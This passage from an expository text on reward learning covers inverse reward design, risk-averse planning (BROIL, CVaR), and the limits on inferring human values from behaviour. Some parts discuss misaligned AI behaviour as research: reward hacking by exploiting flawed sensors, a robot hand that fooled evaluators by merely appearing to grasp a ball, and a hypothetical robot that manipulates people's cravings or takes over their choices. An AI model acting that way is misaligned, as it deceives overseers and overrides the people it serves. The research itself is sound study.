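Now suppose each hypothesis also includes a weight for lava, anywhere from −100 to 100. Neither route touches lava, so this weight is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect the fraction. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the others, its posterior is the same as its prior. The robot therefore learns nothing about lava from Alice's formula, whereas a literal reading of the formula would set the weight to zero.

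In this example Z(w) has two terms. In the full problem it has one for every formula that Alice could have written, and the robot has to solve a planning problem for each formula to find out what behaviour it would produce. The robot can't ignore Z(w) as a constant, because its value depends on w. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. The first sums the exponential over a random sample of formulas. The second replaces the sum over formulas with a sum over paths, which turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. In the second, the robot works out how it would behave in training under Alice's formula, treats that behaviour as β observed demonstrations, and infers a reward function from them.

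### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in simulated grid worlds. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. The test maps were 66.5 per cent dirt, 28.5 per cent grass and 5 per cent lava.

In two simple versions, the robot's features directly indicated the terrain. One version had a separate indicator for lava, which stayed off throughout training. The other modelled reward hacking, in which a robot exploits a flaw in its formula. Here the robot had two sensors. They agreed about every cell in training, but in the test one read lava as grass and the other read it as target.

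In two harder versions, no feature directly identified a cell's terrain. Each cell instead produced 50 numbers drawn from a distribution that depended on its terrain. The simulated designer scored the target at 1, dirt at 0.1 and grass at −0.2, but left out lava. In one version, the designer fitted a linear formula that predicted these scores from the raw numbers. In the other, a classifier first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the formula scored the label.

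The robot drew a sample of weight vectors from the posterior and chose the path with the best worst-case score across the sample. It could take the worst case once for the whole path or separately at each step. Suppose one weight vector gives lava −10 and marsh 0, while another gives lava 0 and marsh −10. A path through one cell of each scores −10 if the robot takes the worst case for the whole path, and −20 if it does so at each step. Taking the worst case at each step was substantially more robust. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is because the sample then needs only one weight vector that penalises lava, rather than one that penalises every dangerous terrain at once.

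The posterior alone would not have kept the robot off the lava, because a robot that maximised expected reward would use the mean lava weight. Under a prior symmetric around zero, that mean is zero, the same weight as in the literal reading of Alice's formula.

The baseline robot followed the formula literally, and the measure was the share of runs in which the robot stepped on lava. Inverse reward design reduced that share in both simple versions and did about as well with the formula based on raw numbers. Every method did worse with the classifier, which had a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as target.

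No human designer took part, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues chose their planner by comparing several on the two simple versions. The experiment shows that the method can work, but gives little evidence of how well it would work with real designers. They also acknowledged that such a robot avoids everything unfamiliar, so it would avoid a pot of gold as carefully as lava.

### Zero points and units

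Adding a constant to the value of every path does not change the posterior in inverse reward design, because the constant appears in both the exponential and Z(w) and cancels. But the zero point of each reward function does affect what a worst-case planner chooses, as it did with maximin in the garage.

The garage rewards are relative to doing nothing. Making them relative to the bold action instead means subtracting 10 from every value under the space hypothesis and adding 6 to every value under the keepsake hypothesis. The bold action is then worth 0 under both, the cautious action goes from 1 and 2 to −9 and 8, and doing nothing goes from 0 under both to −10 and 6. Under each hypothesis, the owner ranks the actions in the same order and by the same margins as before. But the bold action now has the best worst case, so a robot that uses maximin empties the garage.

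Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this problem and described it in general terms. If a designer sets the value of one action to zero under every reward function, a worst-case planner will choose that action unless another beats it under all of them. They tried three reference points:

| What has a value of zero | What the robot tends to do when it is very uncertain |
|---|---|
| The starting position | Stay where it is |
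| The average behaviour in training | Behave as it would have in training |
| A benchmark computed from all possible paths | Take a path that compares well with the others under every sampled reward function |

The training reference worked best, which the researchers attributed to the similarity between the training and test maps. They expected the best reference to depend on the situation. For instance, staying put is a sensible default on a lawn but not in the fast lane of a motorway.

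Minimax regret needs no such reference point, because a constant added to every value under one hypothesis cancels out of the regrets. But it still depends on the units. Doubling every reward under the keepsake hypothesis doesn't change the owner's ranking of the actions, but it raises the bold action's regret under that hypothesis from 8 to 16. The cautious action's largest regret is still 9, so the robot now boxes the papers. The table also includes a robot that maximises expected value and gives the space hypothesis a probability of 0.6.

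| Rewards | Maximin | Minimax regret | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | Cautious | Bold | Bold |
| Measured against the bold action | Bold | Bold | Bold |
| Doubled under the keepsake hypothesis | Cautious | Cautious | Cautious |

Maximin happens to give the same answer in the first and last rows, but changing the units can change its choice too. Suppose the robot could also throw out only the junk mail, which is worth 3 if the owner wants the space and 0.8 if the papers are keepsakes. Boxing the papers has the better worst case, 1 against 0.8. If the robot doubles the keepsake rewards, the worst case is still 1 for boxing but rises to 1.6 for throwing out the junk mail, so the robot throws out the junk mail.

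A person's choices can't determine the scale of their rewards. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, point out that in the noisily rational model, doubling the rewards and halving β leaves the probability of every choice unchanged. They therefore consider only weight vectors of length 1. This makes the numbers comparable, but it assigns weights of the same overall size to someone who cares mildly about everything and someone who cares intensely. The result also depends on how the designer measures the features, since a weight on distance in metres becomes a different number in feet.

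### Mixing the average with the worst cases

A robot that always plans for the worst sampled reward function may be too cautious to be useful. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) compares a self-driving car that encounters an unknown object on the road with a robot vacuum cleaner that encounters an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. The car should slow down or change lanes, but the vacuum cleaner faces much less risk. The paper's method, BROIL, lets the user choose how cautious the robot should be.

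BROIL measures the danger of a policy by its conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over a stated worst fraction of cases. The cases here are reward functions drawn from the posterior. With α = 0.95, CVaR is the average over the worst 5 per cent of them. An older measure, value at risk, uses only the cut-off where the worst 5 per cent begins. It therefore ignores how bad the results beyond the cut-off are, and finding the policy that maximises it is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known algorithm solves it efficiently in general. BROIL picks the policy that maximises

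λ × E[ψ] + (1 − λ) × CVaR[ψ]

where ψ is the policy's performance under a sampled reward function. With λ = 1, this is the policy for the mean reward function that Ramachandran and Amir recommended. With λ = 0, only the worst cases count.

Suppose the garage robot gives the space hypothesis a probability of 0.6 and looks at the worst fifth of cases. The bold action has an expected value of 3.6 and a CVaR of −6, because the worst fifth all fall under the keepsake hypothesis. The cautious action has an expected value of 1.4 and a CVaR of 1. The robot chooses the bold action if λ is above about 0.76. If the space hypothesis has a probability of 0.99, the keepsake hypothesis accounts for only a twentieth of the worst fifth. The CVaR of the bold action is then 9.2, and the robot empties the garage whatever λ is, though under maximin it would still box the papers.

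Brown and colleagues showed how to find the best policy with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve in polynomial time. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. The expected return is then a weighted sum of these frequencies, and linear constraints ensure that the frequencies are consistent with how the robot moves between states. CVaR is harder to include, because the cases that count as worst depend on the policy. Brown and colleagues use a known formula that replaces it with a maximum over one extra number, σ:

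CVaR[ψ] = max over σ of { σ − E[max(0, σ − ψ)] / (1 − α) }

The program chooses σ and the frequencies together. For a grid of 3,600 cells, this took about two minutes on a laptop, not counting the time to compute the posterior.

They tested BROIL on two small problems. In one, a factory must decide when to replace the parts of ageing machines. Neglecting a machine usually costs little but occasionally a lot. The factory never replaced parts with λ = 1, but with λ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest of four stages and sometimes in the two stages before that. Intermediate values of λ slightly reduced the expected return but greatly improved the worst cases.

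In the other problem, the robot saw one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells. The demonstrator stayed on white, which left the penalty for red uncertain. With λ = 1, the robot took a shortcut through the red cells. With λ = 0, its behaviour depended on the reference point, even though the posterior and α stayed the same. When Brown and colleagues measured the robot's return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red cells. When they measured the return on its own, it cut through one red cell, because white cells probably carried a penalty too and the longer route crossed more of them.

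On this second problem, BROIL did better than a risk-neutral method and an older worst-case method on both expected return and CVaR. However, Brown and colleagues scored all the methods on the posterior that BROIL had optimised against, which gave it an advantage. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extended the method to continuous states and to environments with unknown dynamics.

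In August 2026, Bajgar and colleagues compared policies optimised for the mean reward with policies that maximised CVaR on 100 random grids. They computed the posterior in three ways: slow, near-exact sampling, their own faster approximation, and an earlier approximation called AVRIL. In the table, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy for the true reward scores 100. The last two columns show the average score over the near-exact posterior and the average over its worst tenth.

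| Posterior used for planning | Goal | True reward | Posterior average | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-exact sampling | Mean | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| Near-exact sampling | CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| Bajgar and colleagues | Mean | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| Bajgar and colleagues | CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | Mean | −22.2 | 5.4 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL | CVaR | 36.7 | 27.1 | 14.0 |

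With near-exact sampling, caution lowered performance by 4.4 points on average, raised it by 2.2 in the worst tenth, and made almost no difference under the true reward. With Bajgar and colleagues' own approximation, caution lowered performance by about 17 points on average and raised it by less than one in the worst tenth, which they attribute to errors in the tail of the posterior. Caution helped most with AVRIL, which was badly overconfident. Its 90 per cent intervals contained the true reward only 52 per cent of the time.

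These grids favoured a Bayesian robot because Bajgar and colleagues drew the true rewards from the robot's prior and gave the robot the correct β. The results therefore show how much caution reduces performance when the robot's model is right, but not how much it would help if the model were wrong.

### Features that nobody listed

Inverse reward design and BROIL are cautious only where the sampled reward functions disagree. Suppose the garage robot has features for floor space cleared and time taken, but none for what is written on the paper. A love letter and a flyer of the same size then have identical features, so every possible set of weights gives them the same reward, and no choice of α or λ makes the robot more careful with the letter than with the flyer.

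The lava experiment did not fully test this case. Even in the harder versions, lava produced different raw numbers from the other terrains, so some sets of weights could penalise it. The version with the classifier came closest, since a lava cell labelled "dirt" has the same reward as dirt, and the method struggled there. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accepted that their method can't be expected to work unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. A robot that described terrain only by its colour values, for example, would probably have no such approximation among its linear reward functions.

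A designer can avoid the problem on a small grid by giving every cell its own unknown reward, as Bajgar and colleagues did. But if those rewards are independent under the prior, learning about one cell doesn't directly inform the robot about another. Their demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, so the robot remained very uncertain about many of the rest. The best policy for the true reward did not specifically avoid those cells and scored −4.1 in the worst tenth of the posterior.

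*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a policy against adversarial rewards that have a fixed correlation with the designer's formula, without using a posterior. The method still depends on a good choice of features, which the paper calls "a fundamental and unresolved challenge".

Bobu and colleagues found a way for a robot to notice that a feature may be missing. The robot infers β together with the weights instead of treating it as fixed. It infers a high β for weights that explain what the person does, and a low β for all weights if none of them explain it. Their example was a robot arm that carried a cup and had features for efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. After a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot found the right weights and gave them the highest β. After a demonstration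 of keeping the cup away from a person's body, for which it had no feature, the posterior was spread almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β. The robot could then stop and ask for clarification, or ignore the input.

The garage owner kept five letters out of ten for the town archive, which left the robot at even odds between its two hypotheses. If the robot also infers β, it finds those ten choices 3.3 times as likely under β = 0 as under β = 1, and about 5,000 times as likely as under β = 3. It therefore learns that neither hypothesis explains the owner's choices, but it still can't tell whether the owner is choosing at random or has a reason that isn't among its hypotheses.

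This method also needs input that none of the robot's hypotheses can explain. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot may find a passable explanation among its existing features and treat the rest as noise, particularly if it has many hypotheses. The method can't help a robot that encounters lava if no person has reacted to lava before.

Two studies from 2026 deal with features that are on the robot's list but that a person neglected while teaching. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) uses the fact that a feature tends to vary little across demonstrations if the person is paying attention to it. If a cup passes a laptop at a different distance each time, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been busy keeping the cup upright. The robot tells the person that it is uncertain about the laptop and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with 12 people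 and a real robot arm, this raised the score of the learned reward by 0.021 on average, on a scale where 1 is the full range of possible rewards. Extra demonstrations without guidance lowered it by 0.018. The robot always named the right feature, however, so the study tested the explanations and not the robot's ability to detect which feature had been neglected.

In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), a robot that has learned from a person's demonstrations asks the person to choose between two movements. It keeps what it learned about the features the person attended to and gives the neglected features a flat prior. Its questions then concentrate on the neglected features, and it tells the person which features to consider. In simulation, the new prior did up to 30.8 per cent better than the standard method when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study,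 the prior and the guidance on features each improved the learned reward, and combining them worked better than either alone.

Both studies assume a supplied list of candidate features, and both use a language model to decide which are irrelevant to the task. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, the robot starts with a prior that concentrates the weights of the features judged irrelevant near zero. When it tells people what to consider, it also assumes that these features don't affect their answers. If the language model wrongly dismisses a feature, no answer to those questions can raise its weight.

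## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes

The robots described so far start with a fixed model of how people choose, usually that they pick better options more often than worse ones. If the model is wrong, the robot can mistake a bad habit for a value. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, that a robot can't learn both the reward function and the model of how people choose from behaviour alone, even if it sees all of their behaviour.

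Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner, which contains all the person's skills and biases, takes a reward function and returns a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. If the person's policy is π, the robot has to find a pair (p, R) for which p(R) = π. They assume that the robot is given π in full, including what the person would do in situations that have never come up, so watching the person for longer can't help.

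Suppose someone always buys a donut when they could have bought a salad. At least four pairs fit:

| Planner | Reward function | What a helpful robot should do |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best option | Donuts are better | Buy donuts |
| Picks the worst option | Salad is better | Buy salad |
| Buys a donut whatever the reward | Everything is worth 0 | Anything, since nothing matters |
| Gives in to whatever is tempting | Salad is better | Buy salad |

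For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so someone who pursues R competently behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets every choice backwards. A planner that always returns the observed policy π is compatible with any reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule any of them out. Armstrong and Mindermann add, from earlier work on corrupted reward signals, that whatever a robot in this position does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

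Several reward functions also fitted the expert's behaviour in Ramachandran and Amir's four-state example. A robot could tell those apart by watching an optimal expert in enough different environments, but that doesn't work when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores rewards can match the person's behaviour in every environment.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

When too many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured each pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it.

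The shortest program for a planner and reward function that together fit the person's behaviour, π, becomes a program for π with a few extra lines that run the planner on the reward function. A few more lines turn this into a degenerate pair, which fits the behaviour but doesn't explain it. One such pair is a planner that always returns π, with a reward of 0 for everything. Another is a planner that chooses the action with the largest immediate reward, with a reward function that gives 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else. A third reverses the signs of both the planner and the reward function in the second pair. All three are at most a few lines longer than the shortest pair that fits. Reversing both signs of the pair we intend the robot to find also takes only a few lines, so simplicity barely distinguishes what the person wants from its exact opposite.

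The argument assumes a programming language in which these steps take only a few lines. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the steps never add more than c bits. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the intended pair and every other pair has a very long program. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the inventor had built that answer into the language. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

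A small difference in length can still matter a lot, because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. A pair that is 10 bits shorter is about 1,000 times as likely. The proofs don't rule out that the intended pair is the shortest by such a margin, but Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is much longer than the degenerate pairs, because it has to record the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the strength of this effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and some change their minds when a researcher argues with them. The conjecture is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their case for it is mostly qualitative.

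They also considered other measures of simplicity. Counting a program's running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores rewards, because that planner runs about as fast as π. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function doesn't help either, because each degenerate pair has a very simple planner or a very simple reward function. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but a combination that uses one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

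### Two priors, one diet

In a less extreme case, a robot watches someone choose between a donut and a salad, and considers two hypotheses. Under the "taste" hypothesis, a donut is worth 1 more than a salad, and the person is noisily rational with β = 1. Under the "temptation" hypothesis, a salad is worth 1 more, but the person chooses as if a donut within reach had a bonus of 2. Under both hypotheses, the person chooses as if the donut were worth 1 more, so both predict a 0.73 probability of choosing the donut.

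Every choice the robot sees is equally likely under the two hypotheses, so its odds never change. A designer who thinks that people mostly buy what they want might give the taste hypothesis a prior of 0.9. After a thousand lunches the probability is still 0.9. The robot expects donuts to be worth 0.8 more than salad, so it fills the kitchen with them. Another designer, who thinks that most people regret their snacks, might start at 0.2. That robot expects donuts to be worth 0.6 less than salad and throws them out. A robot with a credal set that runs from 0.2 to 0.9 would keep the whole range and remain unable to rank donuts against salad.

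The robot could watch the person order tomorrow's lunch, when no donut is within reach. The temptation hypothesis gives salad a probability of 0.73, and the taste hypothesis gives it 0.27, so repeated salad orders favour the temptation hypothesis. But the person might instead like donuts and order salad in advance to look virtuous, as if salad then had a bonus of 2. This "virtue" hypothesis predicts donuts at the counter and salad in advance orders with exactly the same probabilities as the temptation hypothesis. Observing more situations can separate two given hypotheses, but another planner will always fit the behaviour.

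*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) reports a similar disagreement between two models of a simulated person who ate at a donut shop twice and at a vegetarian café once. Only one model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its value. People who discount this way may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days, but take the 100 dollars when the 30th day arrives. The model with discounting gave a probability of 0.59 that the person preferred the café. The other model inferred a preference for donuts and could explain the café visit only as noise.

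The choice of planner matters even more if the robot can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if the robot gives a small probability to the hypothesis that people still choose rationally after someone has manipulated them, it may gain by making a person crave something very easy to supply. If the person is not fully rational to begin with, the robot also gains by taking over their choices to correct their mistakes.

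### Where the missing assumption could come from

One reply to the theorem is that psychologists already know a lot about how people go wrong, and designers can build this knowledge into the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this could work. They call such knowledge a normative assumption, because it includes a judgement about which choices count as mistakes. But even a well-studied bias can be modelled in more than one way. Hyperbolic discounting, for example, can lead someone to plan to buy a gym membership and exercise, then lose interest after buying it. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) describes several ways to turn hyperbolic discounting into a model of such a person. In the model that Evans and colleagues used, a naive person doesn't foresee giving in to temptation at a donut shop, while a sophisticated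 one takes a longer route to avoid it.

Another reply is to look inside the person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and expect to lose because he looks confident. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and the call fits both. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when it expects to win or when it expects to lose. But we would have to trust that a variable named "probability of winning" represents that probability, and brains don't have labelled variables.

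A robot could also learn from how people explain each other's behaviour. Evans and colleagues studied 120 people who had seen evidence that a walker preferred a café to a donut shop. They showed these people a path that headed for the café and then turned off to the donut shop, or one that took a detour around the shop. People gave the highest ratings to explanations about temptation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can agree in this way only because they share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. A robot could adopt those assumptions by asking people about them. But the answers are behaviour too, so the robot has to assume that they are sincere and well informed. They also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions.

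The theorem allows for all these remedies, since each adds an assumption that behaviour can't supply. It also doesn't show that the assumption must be elaborate. If the robot assumes that people usually choose what is better for them, it can already rule out the planner that gets everything backwards, but it also rules out the temptation hypothesis, which may be true.

### How accurate the model has to be

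In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which wrong assumptions about a person still let a robot with unlimited data learn a good reward function.

| What the robot assumes | What is true | What the robot is sure to get right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Anything else | Nothing |
| The person is noisily rational | Noisily rational, with a different β | The ranking of all policies |
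| The person is noisily rational | The person sometimes takes every action, and takes the best ones most often | Which policies are best |
| A certain discount rate | A different discount rate | Nothing |
| A certain model of how actions lead to outcomes | A different model | Nothing |

In the garage, a wrong β made the robot overconfident after a few letters. With unlimited data, a wrong β changes the scale of the inferred rewards but not their order. The person who gives in to temptation is a more serious problem, because they choose the worse option most often.

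Skalse and Abate (2024) showed in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a nearly correct discount rate does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they had expected in 2023. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, where two functions rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. However small the mistake in the discount rate, the error cannot be guaranteed to stay below 0.5, a distance they describe as very large. The same holds for mistakes about how actions lead to outcomes.

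Suppose a reward function adds 900 for entering a room and subtracts 1,000 for leaving it one step later. If a person values reward one step later at 0.90 of reward now, the penalty is worth 900 at the time of entry, so the two terms cancel and don't affect behaviour. A robot that assumes a discount factor of 0.90 therefore can't tell whether the person's reward function includes these terms. If the true factor is 0.91, the penalty is worth 910 and each visit loses 10. Scaling up both terms would make this loss arbitrarily large.

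Small errors in the observed behaviour can do even more damage. If keeping a letter is worth 0.01 more than binning it, a noisily rational owner with β = 1 keeps it 50.25 per cent of the time. If binning is worth 0.01 more, the owner keeps it 49.75 per cent of the time, so opposite values produce behaviour that differs by only half a percentage point. Skalse and Abate proved that for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward function, including the noisily rational one, no guarantee of an error below 1 holds under even tiny changes in behaviour. Someone who cares a great deal but chooses very unreliably would behave in the same way as this owner, so the near-even split does not show that the owner would lose little if the robot got it wrong.

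These results concern the worst case over a very wide range of reward functions. If the robot knows that the person cares about only one event, for example, the discount rate no longer affects which policies are best. A prior that favours a narrow set of reward functions can help in the same way, but the narrower the set, the more likely it is to leave out the true one.

A robot also can't rely on the accuracy of its predictions to detect a wrong model. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99 per cent of their actions correctly, and a model with the right goal but slightly wrong details may predict fewer. In another example, someone has nine days to write a paper and starts on the last one. If the robot models the writer as optimal but noisy, after six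 days it is almost certain that the writer doesn't care about the paper. When the writer finally does the work, the robot attributes the whole episode to noise and returns to roughly its initial beliefs. If its model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, the robot never becomes confident that the writer doesn't care.

### Options that the person didn't have

A robot can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose the garage bin is locked, so the owner has to keep all ten letters. Keeping them is then no evidence of what the owner values. But a robot that thinks the owner could have thrown them away multiplies the odds of the keepsake hypothesis by 2.7 for each letter kept, going from even odds to about 22,000 to 1.

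Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, tested such mistakes in four simulated grid worlds with lava. A simulated person showed the robot the best path from one list, and the robot interpreted it as the best path from another. Regret is how much worse the robot did than it would have with the correct list, so negative regret means the mistake helped. Each row covers 24 trials.

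| The robot's list, compared with the person's | Who has the best path on their list | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some paths out | Both | 0.04 |
| Has extra paths | Both | −0.04 |
| Leaves some out and has extras | Both | −0.001 |
| Has extra paths | Only the robot | 0.228 |
| Leaves some out and has extras | Only the robot | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very large regrets, the highest being 24.7. In these cases the person had only bad paths to choose from, and the one they picked was the worst on the robot's list. For example, one simulated person chose the path with slightly less lava, but every other path on the robot's list was shorter and had even less lava, so the robot concluded that the person preferred long paths through lava.

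The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 match in size because of a theorem. If the person would choose the same path from either list, swapping the person's list with the robot's reverses the sign of the regret, so the average regret is zero when both arrangements are equally likely.

Freedman and colleagues drew these lists at random, but people don't overlook options at random. In a more realistic test, the person considered only paths that ended at the goal, and so never thought of one that avoided the lava. The robot assumed that they had rejected it, and its regret was 0.666. Freedman and colleagues suggest giving the robot a long list, which makes the disasters less likely. A long list doesn't help in another of their examples, in which a shopper notices only an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging. The robot knows that a cheaper packet with more peanuts was on the shelf, and concludes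 that the shopper prefers to pay more for fewer peanuts.

### What the evaluator thought they saw

People who rate an AI system's behaviour can be mistaken about what the system did. In an early experiment, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but it looked as if it was grasping the ball, so evaluators rated it well. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that the system should interpret the rating as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened.

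In their model, a person values behaviour by its features, such as "the ball is grasped" and "the ball is damaged". Write R(ω) for the value of feature ω, λ(ω) for how far the feature is really present, and ε(ω) for how far the evaluator believes it is present:

true value = Σ λ(ω) × R(ω)

rating = Σ ε(ω) × R(ω)

Suppose the evaluator gives a score of 5 to a video in which they believe the hand has grasped the ball without damaging it. If the system knows ε, it learns that a grasp is worth 5. If it also knows λ, it can work out that a hand in front of the ball is worth 0, although the evaluator gave that video a 5.

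The system still has no information about damage. If the evaluator never believes that a ball is damaged, the ratings fit a weight of −100 as well as a weight of 100, just as Alice's formula fitted every weight for lava. If the evaluator rates a video 2 and believes it shows both a grasp and damage, the weight of damage must be −3. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if the ratings determine the true value of every possible behaviour. This happens, for example, when every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator has believed were present.

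All this assumes that the system knows what the evaluator believes, but nobody has a list of the features a person has in mind. Lang and Forré therefore look for a broader model that covers the true one. Whatever the evaluator's values are, a covering model can reproduce both their ratings and the true value of every behaviour. It can contain features the evaluator never thinks about, but weighted sums of its features must yield the evaluator's features, both as they really were and as the evaluator believed them to be. If the covering model is also complete, the system can use it in place of the true one.

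Meeting both conditions at once is hard. Extra features make the model more likely to cover the true one, but they also add weights that the system has to estimate from the ratings. If the designer adds a feature for scratches and the evaluator never believes that a ball is scratched, the system can't tell whether scratches matter.

Lang and Forré suggest building a covering model from the internal representations of a large AI model. Other researchers have found linear maps from such representations to concepts that people can interpret, and covering requires this kind of translation. The suggestion is preliminary, and their paper is theoretical. Their approach also assumes that the ratings follow from the evaluator's values in the way the formula describes. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that an assumption of this kind is unavoidable. If an evaluator misread the scale and gave low numbers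 to what they liked, every learned weight would have the wrong sign, even with a complete model.

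## Worst-case choice over every reward function that fits the evidence

Even a robot with a correct model of how people choose may find that several reward functions fit everything it has seen. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call a reward function partially identifiable if several candidates would still fit with unlimited data. A Bayesian robot would weight these candidates by its prior. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, instead have the robot keep them all, unweighted, and pick the answer whose largest possible error is smallest.

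### Turning feedback into constraints

In this method, each piece of feedback is a constraint on the reward function. G is the total reward of a single path, and J is the expected total reward of a policy.

| Feedback | Reward functions that remain |
|---|---|
| An expert's policy is optimal | J(expert) = J(best policy) |
| An expert's policy is at most t short of optimal | J(expert) ≥ J(best policy) − t |
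| A person prefers path 2 to path 1 | G(path 1) ≤ G(path 2) |
| A person prefers driver 2's behaviour to driver 1's | J(driver 1) ≤ J(driver 2) |
| A noisily rational person picks path 1 with probability q | exp(G(path 1)) / (exp(G(path 1)) + exp(G(path 2))) = q |

The comparison of drivers, which is new in the paper, covers cases where a person watches two others work and says who did better. A noisily rational person also fits the scheme, but only if the robot knows the probability q, which a single choice doesn't reveal.

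The feasible set is the intersection of these constraints, so new feedback can shrink it but can't enlarge it.

Suppose the garage holds letters and photographs. A letter is worth L to the owner and a photograph is worth P, both between 0 and 1. The owner has room for one more thing and saves a photograph instead of a letter, so P ≥ L. Later the owner saves three letters instead of a photograph, so 3L ≥ P. The feasible set now contains every pair of values for which a photograph is worth at least one letter and at most three.

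The constraints can come from people with different levels of skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) start from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far they fall short of the best policy. A new demonstrator is sure to narrow the feasible set if they do things that no earlier demonstrator did and their declared limit is low enough. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can come close to the reward functions that make the best policy optimal, even if no demonstrator is nearly optimal. The demonstrators must together expose every badly wrong reward function, and the declared limits must be only slightly above the actual shortfalls.

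### Choosing by the largest loss

How much the remaining uncertainty matters depends on what the robot will do with the reward function. Lazzati and Metelli describe each use by a set of possible answers and a loss L(r, x), which measures how bad answer x is if r is the true reward function. The loss is the regret if the answer is a plan, or the distance from the true number if the answer is a number.

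Most existing methods pick any reward function that fits the evidence and then act as if it were true, which can go badly wrong. Suppose the robot knows only that an expert's policy is optimal. A reward function that gives 0 to everything fits, because it makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. A robot that picked it could do anything, and its loss could be as large as the task allows. Copying the expert in the same environment would have lost nothing under any reward function that fits the evidence. Picking an arbitrary fit also gives the user no estimate of how large the loss might be.

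Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the answer x that minimises

max over r in the feasible set of L(r, x)

When the answer is a plan, this is minimax regret, the rule under which the garage robot threw everything out.

They call the smallest achievable value of this maximum the uninformativeness of the feedback. Skalse and colleagues had used a stricter test, which feedback passes only if every remaining reward function leads to the same answer. Suppose three actions are worth 1, 0 and 0 under one candidate, and 0.95, 1 and 0 under another. The best action differs between the candidates, so the feedback fails that test. But the first action is at most 0.05 worse than the best one whichever candidate is true, which may be good enough.

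Lazzati and Metelli write that their problem isn't Bayesian, because they have no distribution over reward functions and know only that the true one is in the feasible set. This argument for using no probabilities assumes that the robot has been given no prior. It doesn't show that a robot could never have good grounds for one.

### The midpoint

Rob-ReL, the paper's algorithm, estimates how strongly a person prefers one policy to another. Under each candidate r, the answer is the difference between the two policies' expected rewards. Let m be the smallest difference that any reward function in the feasible set gives, and M the largest. An estimate x can then be too high by at most x − m and too low by at most M − x, so its largest error is

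max(x − m, M − x)

Raising x increases the first term and reduces the second, so the maximum is smallest where the two are equal. This gives

x = (M + m) / 2, with a largest error of (M − m) / 2

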